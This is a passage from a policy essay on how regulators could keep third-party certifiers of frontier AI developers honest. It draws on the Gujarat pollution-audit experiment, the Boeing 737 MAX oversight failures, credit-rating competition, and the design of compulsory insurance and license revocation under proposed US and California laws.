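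- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with what another team found shortly afterward.

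Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat visits showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the law without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, since a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

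Emissions were also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator could cut off a plant's water or electricity, and had done so at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

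Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say exactly how much each one contributed, though they have some nonexperimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also explain why each change depends on the others. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from secretly paying for a better report. With repeat measurements alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose whom to hire. And an assigned auditor would have little reason to do the work properly if the fee didn't cover the cost.

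### What AI certification could copy

California's "market rate" rule for fees is a poor safeguard if the market rate is the price of a cheap, worthless report, as it was in Gujarat. The Government Operations Agency could instead require IVOs to show that their fees cover the tests they promise. The Gujarat rules also suggest that rotation and the threat of losing a license may not be enough when the client still chooses the certifier.

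Repeat examinations would be easy to add to the FRONTIER Act because the bill would already let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. The order should name a different IVO for the check to be useful. The bill would also let the Under Secretary tell the developer to obtain the extra assessment, in which case the developer might choose both the original examiner and the one checking its findings.

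Checking of this kind is cheaper but less informative when there are few clients. If five very large developers each needed two reports a year, repeating 20% of the ten reports would mean checking only two, far too few to rank the certifiers by accuracy. But the Under Secretary might be able to repeat part of every assessment. If each check cost $1 million, the total would be $10 million a year, which is little for companies that have each spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

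Paying for accuracy is harder to copy. A second team can measure the same smokestack a few days later and compare the results, but nobody can measure the true chance that Larch's model will contribute to a pandemic. Two honest certifiers might also disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. If the government paid certifiers for agreeing with each other, they might all adopt the same conventional opinion.

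Planting problems for certifiers to find is a partial substitute. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The authorizing body could ask Larch to hide 20 weaknesses in a test version of its model. If Quill found 16 and another certifier found seven, the difference would be some evidence of their relative skill. It would be weaker evidence of their honesty unless they believed they were examining the real product, which would require Larch to keep the test secret.

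Random assignment would also work differently with so few companies. Suppose three certifiers serve the frontier developers, and each year the government draws one at random to examine a developer called Larch. Quill, one of the three certifiers, has a 70% chance of examining Larch at least once in three years. Quill could no longer win Larch's business by being lenient, but the two staffs would know each other well, and Quill's testers could still hope for jobs at Larch. Each new certifier would need time to learn Larch's systems, and more outsiders would see Larch's secrets.

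### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Gujarat's regulator punished many polluters once it had the evidence. In aviation, a company influenced both the people who checked its designs and the agency that oversaw them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether the company's designs meet federal requirements. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). A House of Representatives committee investigated for 18 months and found that allowing Boeing employees to act for the FAA had contributed to the oversight failures.

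AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that the arrangement "creates inherent conflicts of interest". In several cases, Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf failed to give the agency important safety information. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of these employees did not tell the FAA about a safety concern raised inside Boeing in 2016, and that Boeing did not change the design enough to address it.

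Axios reports the committee's finding that FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". So a public official who assigns Quill and reads its reports might still side with Larch.

Some caution is needed in applying the Boeing case to AI. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the crashes partly to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers and a lack of transparency by its managers. The case therefore doesn't show that delegation alone caused the crashes. Quill would also be a separate company, so Larch could not deny Quill's testers a promotion, but some of them could lose their jobs if Larch took its business elsewhere.

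The FRONTIER Act addresses the 2016 problem well because a concern included in an IVO's report would go straight to the Under Secretary. Publishing the report would also help if officials ignored their experts, although Larch could redact parts of the public version. California's act is weaker because an IVO's yearly report can omit its findings, so a bad result might never be reported outside Larch.

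### Assigned certifiers and pooled funds

The simplest way to stop developers from choosing lenient certifiers is to let the authorizing body choose. A developer, Larch, would pay a set fee to the state, which would pick a licensed certifier, Quill, and pass the money on. Quill would have no reason to please Larch in the hope of repeat business.

This gives up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, since a certifier with guaranteed work has less reason to develop better tools. Officials could also abuse the power to assign certifiers. An administration in a dispute with Larch might send it the most hostile certifier available, and a friendly administration might send it the most sympathetic. A random draw from certifiers qualified for the particular risk would prevent most of this abuse, but it would not restore the lost competition.

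Assigning certifiers also suits compulsory schemes better than voluntary ones. If Larch can stay out, it may refuse to open its systems to a certifier it has not chosen. A voluntary scheme would have to offer a larger reward to persuade it to take part, and the legal rewards now in force are small.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate among companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial funding.

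That beginning is also the plan's main weakness. If Larch and four other companies each contributed $20 million, Larch would supply a fifth of the fund, the same share it supplied of Quill's income in the earlier example. If companies could leave whenever they liked, the fund might hesitate to send Larch a demanding assessor for fear of losing that $20 million, and this would affect every certifier.

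A compulsory levy would fix this. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Under Secretary to charge large developers for the cost of their registration, and Congress could use a similar fee to pay for assessments. The Under Secretary could then assign IVOs and pay them from the fund, so developers would have no say in either. This seems the best arrangement for catastrophic risks, provided someone regularly repeats the certifiers' work. Testers might still hope for jobs at Larch, so the arrangement would still need something like a waiting period.

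### Compulsory insurance

Weil would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. In an essay also published by the Institute for Law and AI, he argues that insurers would then lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

Suppose an insurer promises to pay up to $1 billion if Larch's model causes harm. If it thinks the yearly chance of a full payout is 1%, it needs to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If it charges $10 million but the true chance is 5%, it will pay out an average of $50 million a year and lose $40 million. It therefore has a strong reason to estimate the risk accurately before setting the price. Quill would receive the same fee even if it made the same mistake.

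Insurers may also consider a wider range of benefits than their clients do. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbors, so its owner gets only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole neighborhood gets much more of it. Similarly, an insurer that covered every frontier developer might pay for safety research that all of them could use.

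This works only for harms the insurer has to pay for. If a certificate gave Larch a full safe harbor from claims over misuse, the insurer would have little reason to worry about misuse. Ball's proposal and Weil's therefore conflict to some extent. Insurers may also monitor their clients poorly, as Lawfare's essay warned.

Insurance would not necessarily replace certifiers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It recommends that governments license IVOs to help insurers check. The insurer could then choose and pay Quill. That would be a large improvement over Larch paying, because the insurer loses money if Quill hides bad news from it before the premium is set.

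#### The limits of insuring a catastrophe

The main difficulty is that the worst harms far exceed what any available insurance policy covers. CSIS says that OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of coverage, and that specialized AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for property damage is more than three times the $300 million reportedly available to OpenAI.

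CSIS finds that generative AI fails a standard test of what insurers can cover on three points: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much insurers know about their customers. Insurers have responded by asking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and state officials have approved more than 80% of these requests.

Losses from AI may also happen at the same time. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are unrelated, it will rarely pay more than twice that. But if all the customers use the same model and its failure hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but one bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

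A cap on coverage also weakens an insurer's incentive to inspect. In the earlier pandemic example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster meant an expected loss to the public of $1 billion a year. An insurer liable for at most $1 billion would expect to lose only $100,000 a year from that danger. That amount would hardly pay for one skilled tester, when the danger would justify a team.

Catastrophe bonds are one of several proposals for finding more money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors put up cash in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose the cash if a defined catastrophe happens. Regulators could require each developer to have a minimum amount of this coverage. The money would already be set aside when needed, but investors would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe and how likely it is.

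Another approach is to make developers insure one another. An article in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them, perhaps through a joint insurer like those formed by many large American law firms. Each developer would then have a financial reason to monitor its rivals' safety, and would understand what it saw better than most insurers would. However, rivals would be reluctant to show each other their models, and even their combined wealth might not cover the worst disasters.

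Government could also act as the insurer. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory program in which developers pay a risk-based fee for each training run above a threshold. He recommends tying the fee to effective computation, though computation is an imperfect measure of risk. CSIS proposes that the government cover catastrophic losses above what private insurers can bear, much as federal law does for nuclear accidents. Victims would be more likely to be compensated, but private insurers would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond their own share.

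Compulsory insurance therefore makes more sense for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. An insurer that covered Larch for $200 million of claims from hospitals and other businesses could reasonably choose Quill, pay for a thorough examination and charge Larch more if the results were bad. For a risk like the pandemic, the government would still need to decide how much examination to require, and to make developers pay for it.

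## Competition between certifiers and the threat of losing a license

Under every American law and bill discussed so far, Larch would choose its own certifier, and certifiers would compete for its business. Fathom expects this competition to drive "a race to the top on evaluations". The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that certifiers would instead lower their standards to attract clients.

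### What competition could improve

Ball wants government to license several certifiers partly to control costs. Regulation tends to become more complex and expensive over time, and a certifier whose clients can leave has a reason to resist this. He also wants certifiers to be able to try different methods. He expects advanced AI to change oversight, for example through automatically written tests or AI agents that watch a developer's systems, and nobody knows yet which approach will work best.

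Certifiers could also specialize. A startup that sells agents built on another company's model probably needs a different examination than the company that trained the model does. One certifier could have standards suited to developers that let anyone download their models, and others could have standards for makers of robots or biological models.

Hadfield and Clark add that certifiers would have a reason to watch one another. If a hypothetical rival, Wren, took clients from Quill by being lenient, Quill would gain by exposing it. Government would also hear from several expert organizations instead of one. But confidentiality agreements would probably stop Quill from seeing much of Wren's work, and officials would have to allow for Quill's interest in making Wren look bad.

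Ball's scheme is voluntary, so certifiers as a group would also compete with the courts. Some people think ordinary tort law reduces harm more effectively and less intrusively, and Ball would let developers test this by choosing between the two systems. Their choices would be weak evidence, though, because developers may prefer the system that prevents less harm.

Some standards work only if nearly everyone uses the same one. In his earlier essay on Hyperdimensional, Ball gives the example of a protocol that lets AI agents communicate. If competition produced a clear winner, he would be happy for lawmakers to make that standard compulsory.

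For now, there is little competition of any kind. Participants in Fathom's Paris workshop said that developers' demand for independent assurance was still weak, and that venture capitalists hesitated to invest because it was not yet clear that the market could grow. The first authorizing body may therefore struggle to find even two good certifiers.

### When the lenient certifier wins

Suppose the certifier Wren asks for fewer tests and corrections than its competitor Quill. The developer Larch's choice between them will depend largely on whether its customers and the courts can tell the two certificates apart.

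A bank that reads both certifiers' reports might see that Quill spent three months attacking the model while Wren spent a week reading policies. If the bank will pay more for a model that Quill has approved, competition encourages certifiers to be strict. If the reports are secret, or only a specialist could compare them, the bank treats the two certifiers alike because both are licensed.

The law can have a similar effect. Under a safe harbor, Wren's certificate would block the hospital's lawsuit just as well as Quill's, so Larch would gain nothing in court from the harder examination. Under California's enacted rule, the hospital's lawyer could tell the jury how little Wren had done, which would make Quill's certificate worth more. A rebuttable presumption falls somewhere between the two. Either certificate would create it, but the hospital might find it easier to overcome if the model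 had obvious faults that Wren had missed.

A stronger legal shield may attract more developers, but it also gives them more reason to look for a lenient certifier. A legislature could reduce this problem by giving more protection to developers who undergo deeper examinations, perhaps using the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

Hadfield and Clark reply that a certifier must achieve the government's chosen outcome to keep its license. That answer works only where officials can measure the outcome. Where they can't, Wren can keep its license without raising its low standards. Hadfield and Clark accept that certifiers might work with their clients to cheat.

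### Evidence from ratings and emissions tests

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the American market until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch's share grew more between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s with those where it grew less.

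As Fitch's market share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting defaults. The decline in accuracy is more worrying than the higher ratings, which alone might only mean that borrowers had become safer.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They argued that the industries where Fitch had a larger market share differed from the rest in ways that also affected ratings. After controlling for those differences, they found no significant relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

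The evidence from car testing is harder to dismiss. New York licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that those with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing their car. The study was not an experiment, but the two results together suggest that garages were lenient because they feared losing business. Bennett and colleagues think price limits made this worse, since a garage that cannot compete on price can still offer an easier test.

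Competition has also raised standards. A.M. Best once had a monopoly on rating insurance companies. In *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market*, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when S&P entered the market, it set a higher standard than A.M. Best for a similar rating. The insurers that bought a second rating from S&P tended to be the stronger ones within each A.M. Best grade. They were apparently willing to try to meet a higher standard because it set them apart from weaker companies with the same grade.

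These cases fit the idea that the result of competition between certifiers depends on who values a strict examination. A driver wants a certificate that makes the car legal, and any garage's certificate does that. A financially strong insurer values a strict examination because it wants to impress customers who care whether it can pay their claims.

A safe harbor would put Larch in much the same position as the driver. But AI certifiers would be free to compete on price, and officials could watch a handful of them far more closely than 11,000 garages. In size and number, they would be more like credit-rating agencies. Bonds default often enough for researchers to check those agencies' accuracy, but with only a few frontier developers and very few catastrophes, a similar decline among AI certifiers could go unnoticed for years.

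The insurance case is the most encouraging. It may apply to risks that Larch's customers care about, such as leaks of their data, but is less likely to apply to attacks on strangers, since few customers will pay extra to prevent them.

### Ball's collective penalty

Ball's main safeguard against lenient certifiers is that revoking a certifier's license removes legal protection from every developer it certified. If Wren lost its license because its poor oversight of one client led to a major harm, Larch would lose its protection too, even if it had done nothing wrong. Larch therefore has a reason to avoid Wren.

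In his essay, Ball imagines a certifier that some outsiders already suspect of being lax. One of its clients releases a model with a well-known weakness, because the fix would use a lot of computing power. An attacker steals data belonging to hundreds of millions of people. State attorneys general investigate, find that the certifier had quietly agreed to overlook some problems, and take away its license. Innocent clients can move to another certifier, but the client that released the model may not find one that will accept it.

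Certifiers do have a reason to turn such clients away. Suppose Quill earns $4 million a year from each of four careful clients, and a reckless fifth client offers the same fee. Accepting would raise Quill's income from $16 million to $20 million a year. But if the new client creates more than a 20% chance that Quill will lose its license and all its income, Quill can expect to earn more by refusing.

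Whether the penalty also deters developers depends on the sums involved. The following figures are illustrative. Over a three-year license, choosing Wren saves Larch $20 million through lower fees, fewer corrections and an earlier release. If Wren loses its license, Larch loses protection worth $50 million. Assuming Quill's license is safe, Larch prefers Quill only if:

*chance of revocation × $50 million > $20 million*

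The chance has to be above 40%. A regulator that catches one lax certifier in three would not change Larch's mind.

The threshold depends heavily on how quickly Larch could replace Wren. If Larch found a new certifier soon enough to lose only $25 million, the chance of revocation would have to exceed 80%. If it lost less than $20 million, even certain revocation would not deter it. Letting innocent clients move elsewhere, as Ball assures they can, makes the penalty fairer but weakens it as a deterrent.

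Timing also weakens the threat, because under the 2025 versions of SB 813 a developer's protection depended on whether the model had a certificate at the time of the injury. Three advocacy groups complained that a developer would keep its protection even after the attorney general had begun to revoke its certifier's designation. Larch could also switch to Quill while Wren was still under investigation. A legislature could remove protection retroactively, from the date Wren's work became inadequate. That would deter developers much more strongly, but it would expose innocent ones to lawsuits over periods when they thought they were protected.

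### When most developers share one certifier

Suppose that five leading developers are choosing certifiers, and that each of Wren's clients has a 15% chance of causing serious harm during the license. The chance that at least one client does so rises from 15% with one client to about 56% with five (1 − 0.85⁵). If officials always revoked the license after a serious harm, a fourth client would push the chance of revocation above 40%, so crowding into Wren would be a mistake.

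But officials may not always revoke Wren's license. Revoking it is fairly easy when Wren has one client. If all five developers use Wren, revocation would expose the whole frontier industry to lawsuits, and the remaining certifiers might not have enough staff to take everyone on. Officials would also face five powerful companies with the same complaint. The third column below is a guess at how officials' willingness to revoke the license might fall as Wren gains clients.

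| Developers using Wren (illustrative) | Chance that at least one causes serious harm | Chance that officials then revoke | Overall chance of revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 90% | 14% |
| 2 | 28% | 80% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 50% | 19% |
| 4 | 48% | 25% | 12% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% | 6% |

The threat of losing a license is weakest when every developer has chosen the lenient certifier, which is the situation Ball designed the threat to prevent. Larch might even prefer a certifier with many clients to one with few, because the larger one is less likely to lose its license.

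Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and sees a benefit in that, since it should discourage officials from revoking a certifier's license over minor faults. But it could also make them reluctant to act on major ones.

The overall chance stays below 40% in every row, so on these figures waiting for accidents would not be enough. If Larch were Wren's only client, inspections would also need about a 31% chance of exposing Wren before any harm occurred and ending its license. The penalty therefore depends on whether officials can recognize a bad certifier from its work.

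### Can officials recognize a bad certifier?

Officials learn little from a clean safety record. Suppose each client of a strict certifier has a 5% chance of causing serious harm during the license term, compared with 15% for each of Wren's clients. With five clients each, the strict certifier would have a 77% chance of a clean record, and Wren would have a 44% chance. Catastrophes are much rarer than this, so nearly every certifier would have a clean record on them.

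Officials would have to examine the certifier's methods, but the Judiciary Committee noted that the 2025 version of SB 813 did not explain how the attorney general's office would monitor certifiers, apart from receiving their self-audits and annual reports. Several groups doubted that the office had the money or technical skill. Ball thinks a federal agency would license certifiers better than any state could, but he designed his proposal for the states because he thought Congress was unlikely to act soon.

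A federal agency could also fail to oversee certifiers adequately. Hadfield and Clark describe federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as grossly underfunded, and say that government inspectors had repeatedly reported it as inadequate. They also say that credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. The FRONTIER Act would give certifiers similar protection from liability, so holding them accountable would depend almost entirely on the Under Secretary.

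Four trade associations opposed AB 1405, a California audit bill, but in their letter they still asked for a system in which auditors face reputational and legal consequences for misconduct or negligence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the letter.

The Under Secretary would at least have better information than California's attorney general would have had. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires each report to describe the certifier's methods and the material it reviewed. The Under Secretary could ask for the evidence behind a report and consult expert panels. This work would still need funding, because the bill's fee on large developers covers only the cost of registering them.

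Supervising a frontier certifier may take almost as much expertise as doing its job. If one certifier says a model's safeguards are adequate and another says they are not, an official without good testers of their own can only guess which is right.

### Grounds for revocation

The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to write rules listing the findings that require revocation, including six that the bill specifies. Four closely match grounds in the 2025 version of SB 813: a misleading plan, failure to follow the plan, lost independence and obsolete methods. The other two are that the certifier has failed to meet its duties under the bill, and that models it verified fall short of the bill's standard for catastrophic risk. SB 813 only allowed the attorney general to revoke a license, while the federal bill would require the Under Secretary to do so. This should make it harder to spare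 a certifier because it has too many clients, though a reluctant Under Secretary could still avoid revoking a license by never making the finding.

The bills also differ on when a certifier could lose its license over its results. In SB 813, that ground applied only after a certified model had caused significant harm. Under the federal bill, a certifier could lose its license because a model's precautions were inadequate, even if no accident had happened. An inspection or a repeat assessment could supply the evidence.

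The bill makes an exception for certifiers that reported the problem. Suppose Quill tells the Under Secretary that Larch's monitoring is too weak and recommends an adequate correction. Larch ignores the advice, and a criminal later uses Larch's model in a catastrophic cyberattack. Quill can keep its license if it shows that Larch's refusal caused the failure and Quill's own work did not. If Quill had left the weakness out of its report to please Larch, it could not use this defense.

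This seems a good rule, since it makes honesty the safest choice for a certifier. But it may also encourage Quill to report every weakness it can think of, in case one of them later causes harm. In a report with 200 recommendations, the three that matter could be hard to find. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring certifiers to rank their findings by severity.

The Judiciary Committee also complained that SB 813 provided no penalty except revocation, no matter how serious or minor the misconduct. California's enacted law allows suspension, and Hadfield and Clark would also let government attach conditions to a license. An official could then bar Wren from taking new clients for six months. Wren would lose income while its current clients kept their protection, so officials might be more willing to act early.

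### Developers left without a certifier

When a certifier loses its license, its clients need time to find another certifier. None of the bills deals with this clearly. The FRONTIER Act's section on certifiers contains no grace period for a developer whose certifier has lost its license. If Quill lost its license and Larch needed 90 days to replace it, fines of up to $1 million a day could in theory reach $90 million.

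A court or prosecutor might well be more lenient, and the Under Secretary could probably add a grace period by rule. Larch would have the most difficulty if the only other licensed certifier were fully booked.

A grace period would weaken Ball's collective penalty, but it might deter developers more by making officials more willing to impose the penalty. Suppose all five developers use Wren, and a grace period halves each one's loss from $50 million to $25 million. Suppose it also raises the chance that officials will revoke Wren's license after a serious harm from 10% to 80%. The overall chance of revocation rises from about 6% to 45%, and each developer's expected loss rises from about $3 million to $11 million. That is still less than the $20 million that Wren saves each developer, so the inspections would remain necessary.

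The grace period should not cover a developer that helped cause the certifier's failure. In Ball's story, the company that had asked its certifier to overlook problems could lose its protection at once, while the innocent one had 90 days to pass a new examination. Officials would need to investigate before deciding which companies were innocent, but they would have to investigate the certifier anyway.

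### One certifier or several

If the state licensed only one certifier, developers could not shop for a lenient one. Scarce experts would work in one place, and every developer would face the same rules. But the state would lose the experimentation and specialization that Ball wants, and officials would have no second opinion. The threat of revocation would hardly be credible, because certification would stop if the only certifier lost its license. That certifier would also have much of a public agency's power with less accountability to voters. If only one organization turns out to be competent, the government might do better to hire its staff.

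With several certifiers, officials need a way to stop the weakest from setting the standard. The simplest is to set minimum requirements, as the Under Secretary would under the FRONTIER Act. These could specify, for example, how long testers must spend attacking a model and what access they must have, which would rule out Wren's week of reading. But certifiers may all do only the minimum, and the minimum may become outdated.

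Repeat checks can find careless work that technically meets the requirements. They were one part of the Gujarat pollution trial, and the FRONTIER Act would allow them. They cost more than written requirements and work best for narrow questions, such as whether a second team can get past a filter that Quill approved.

Published results would help customers, insurers and rival certifiers recognize lenient work. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, as the Assembly committee quotes it, would have evaluators publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its main claims and any objections to its redactions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer redacts the certifier's report and then publishes it. Federal and state attorneys general can challenge a redaction they think is too broad, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to review it. The public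 can't obtain the redacted text through a freedom-of-information request, because the bill exempts the reports.

Published data should also include how often each certifier refuses approval or demands corrections. But a high approval rate may only mean that a certifier has careful clients, and with five developers, one unusual client could change a certifier's rate greatly.

Publication will do more to address risks that customers care about, while repeat checks will do more to address dangers to everyone else. Both could run alongside minimum requirements without government having to choose one certifier's methods for the whole industry.

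Hadfield and Clark suggest a limit on each certifier's market share, which would also make the threat of revocation more credible. If no certifier could examine more than two of the five leading developers, revoking a license would leave at most two without protection. On the illustrative figures, to deter Wren's clients, inspections would then need about a 23% chance of exposing Wren, compared with 36% if all five developers used it. But the limit would require at least three competent certifiers. Until that many exist, officials would have to rely mainly on minimum requirements and repeat checks.
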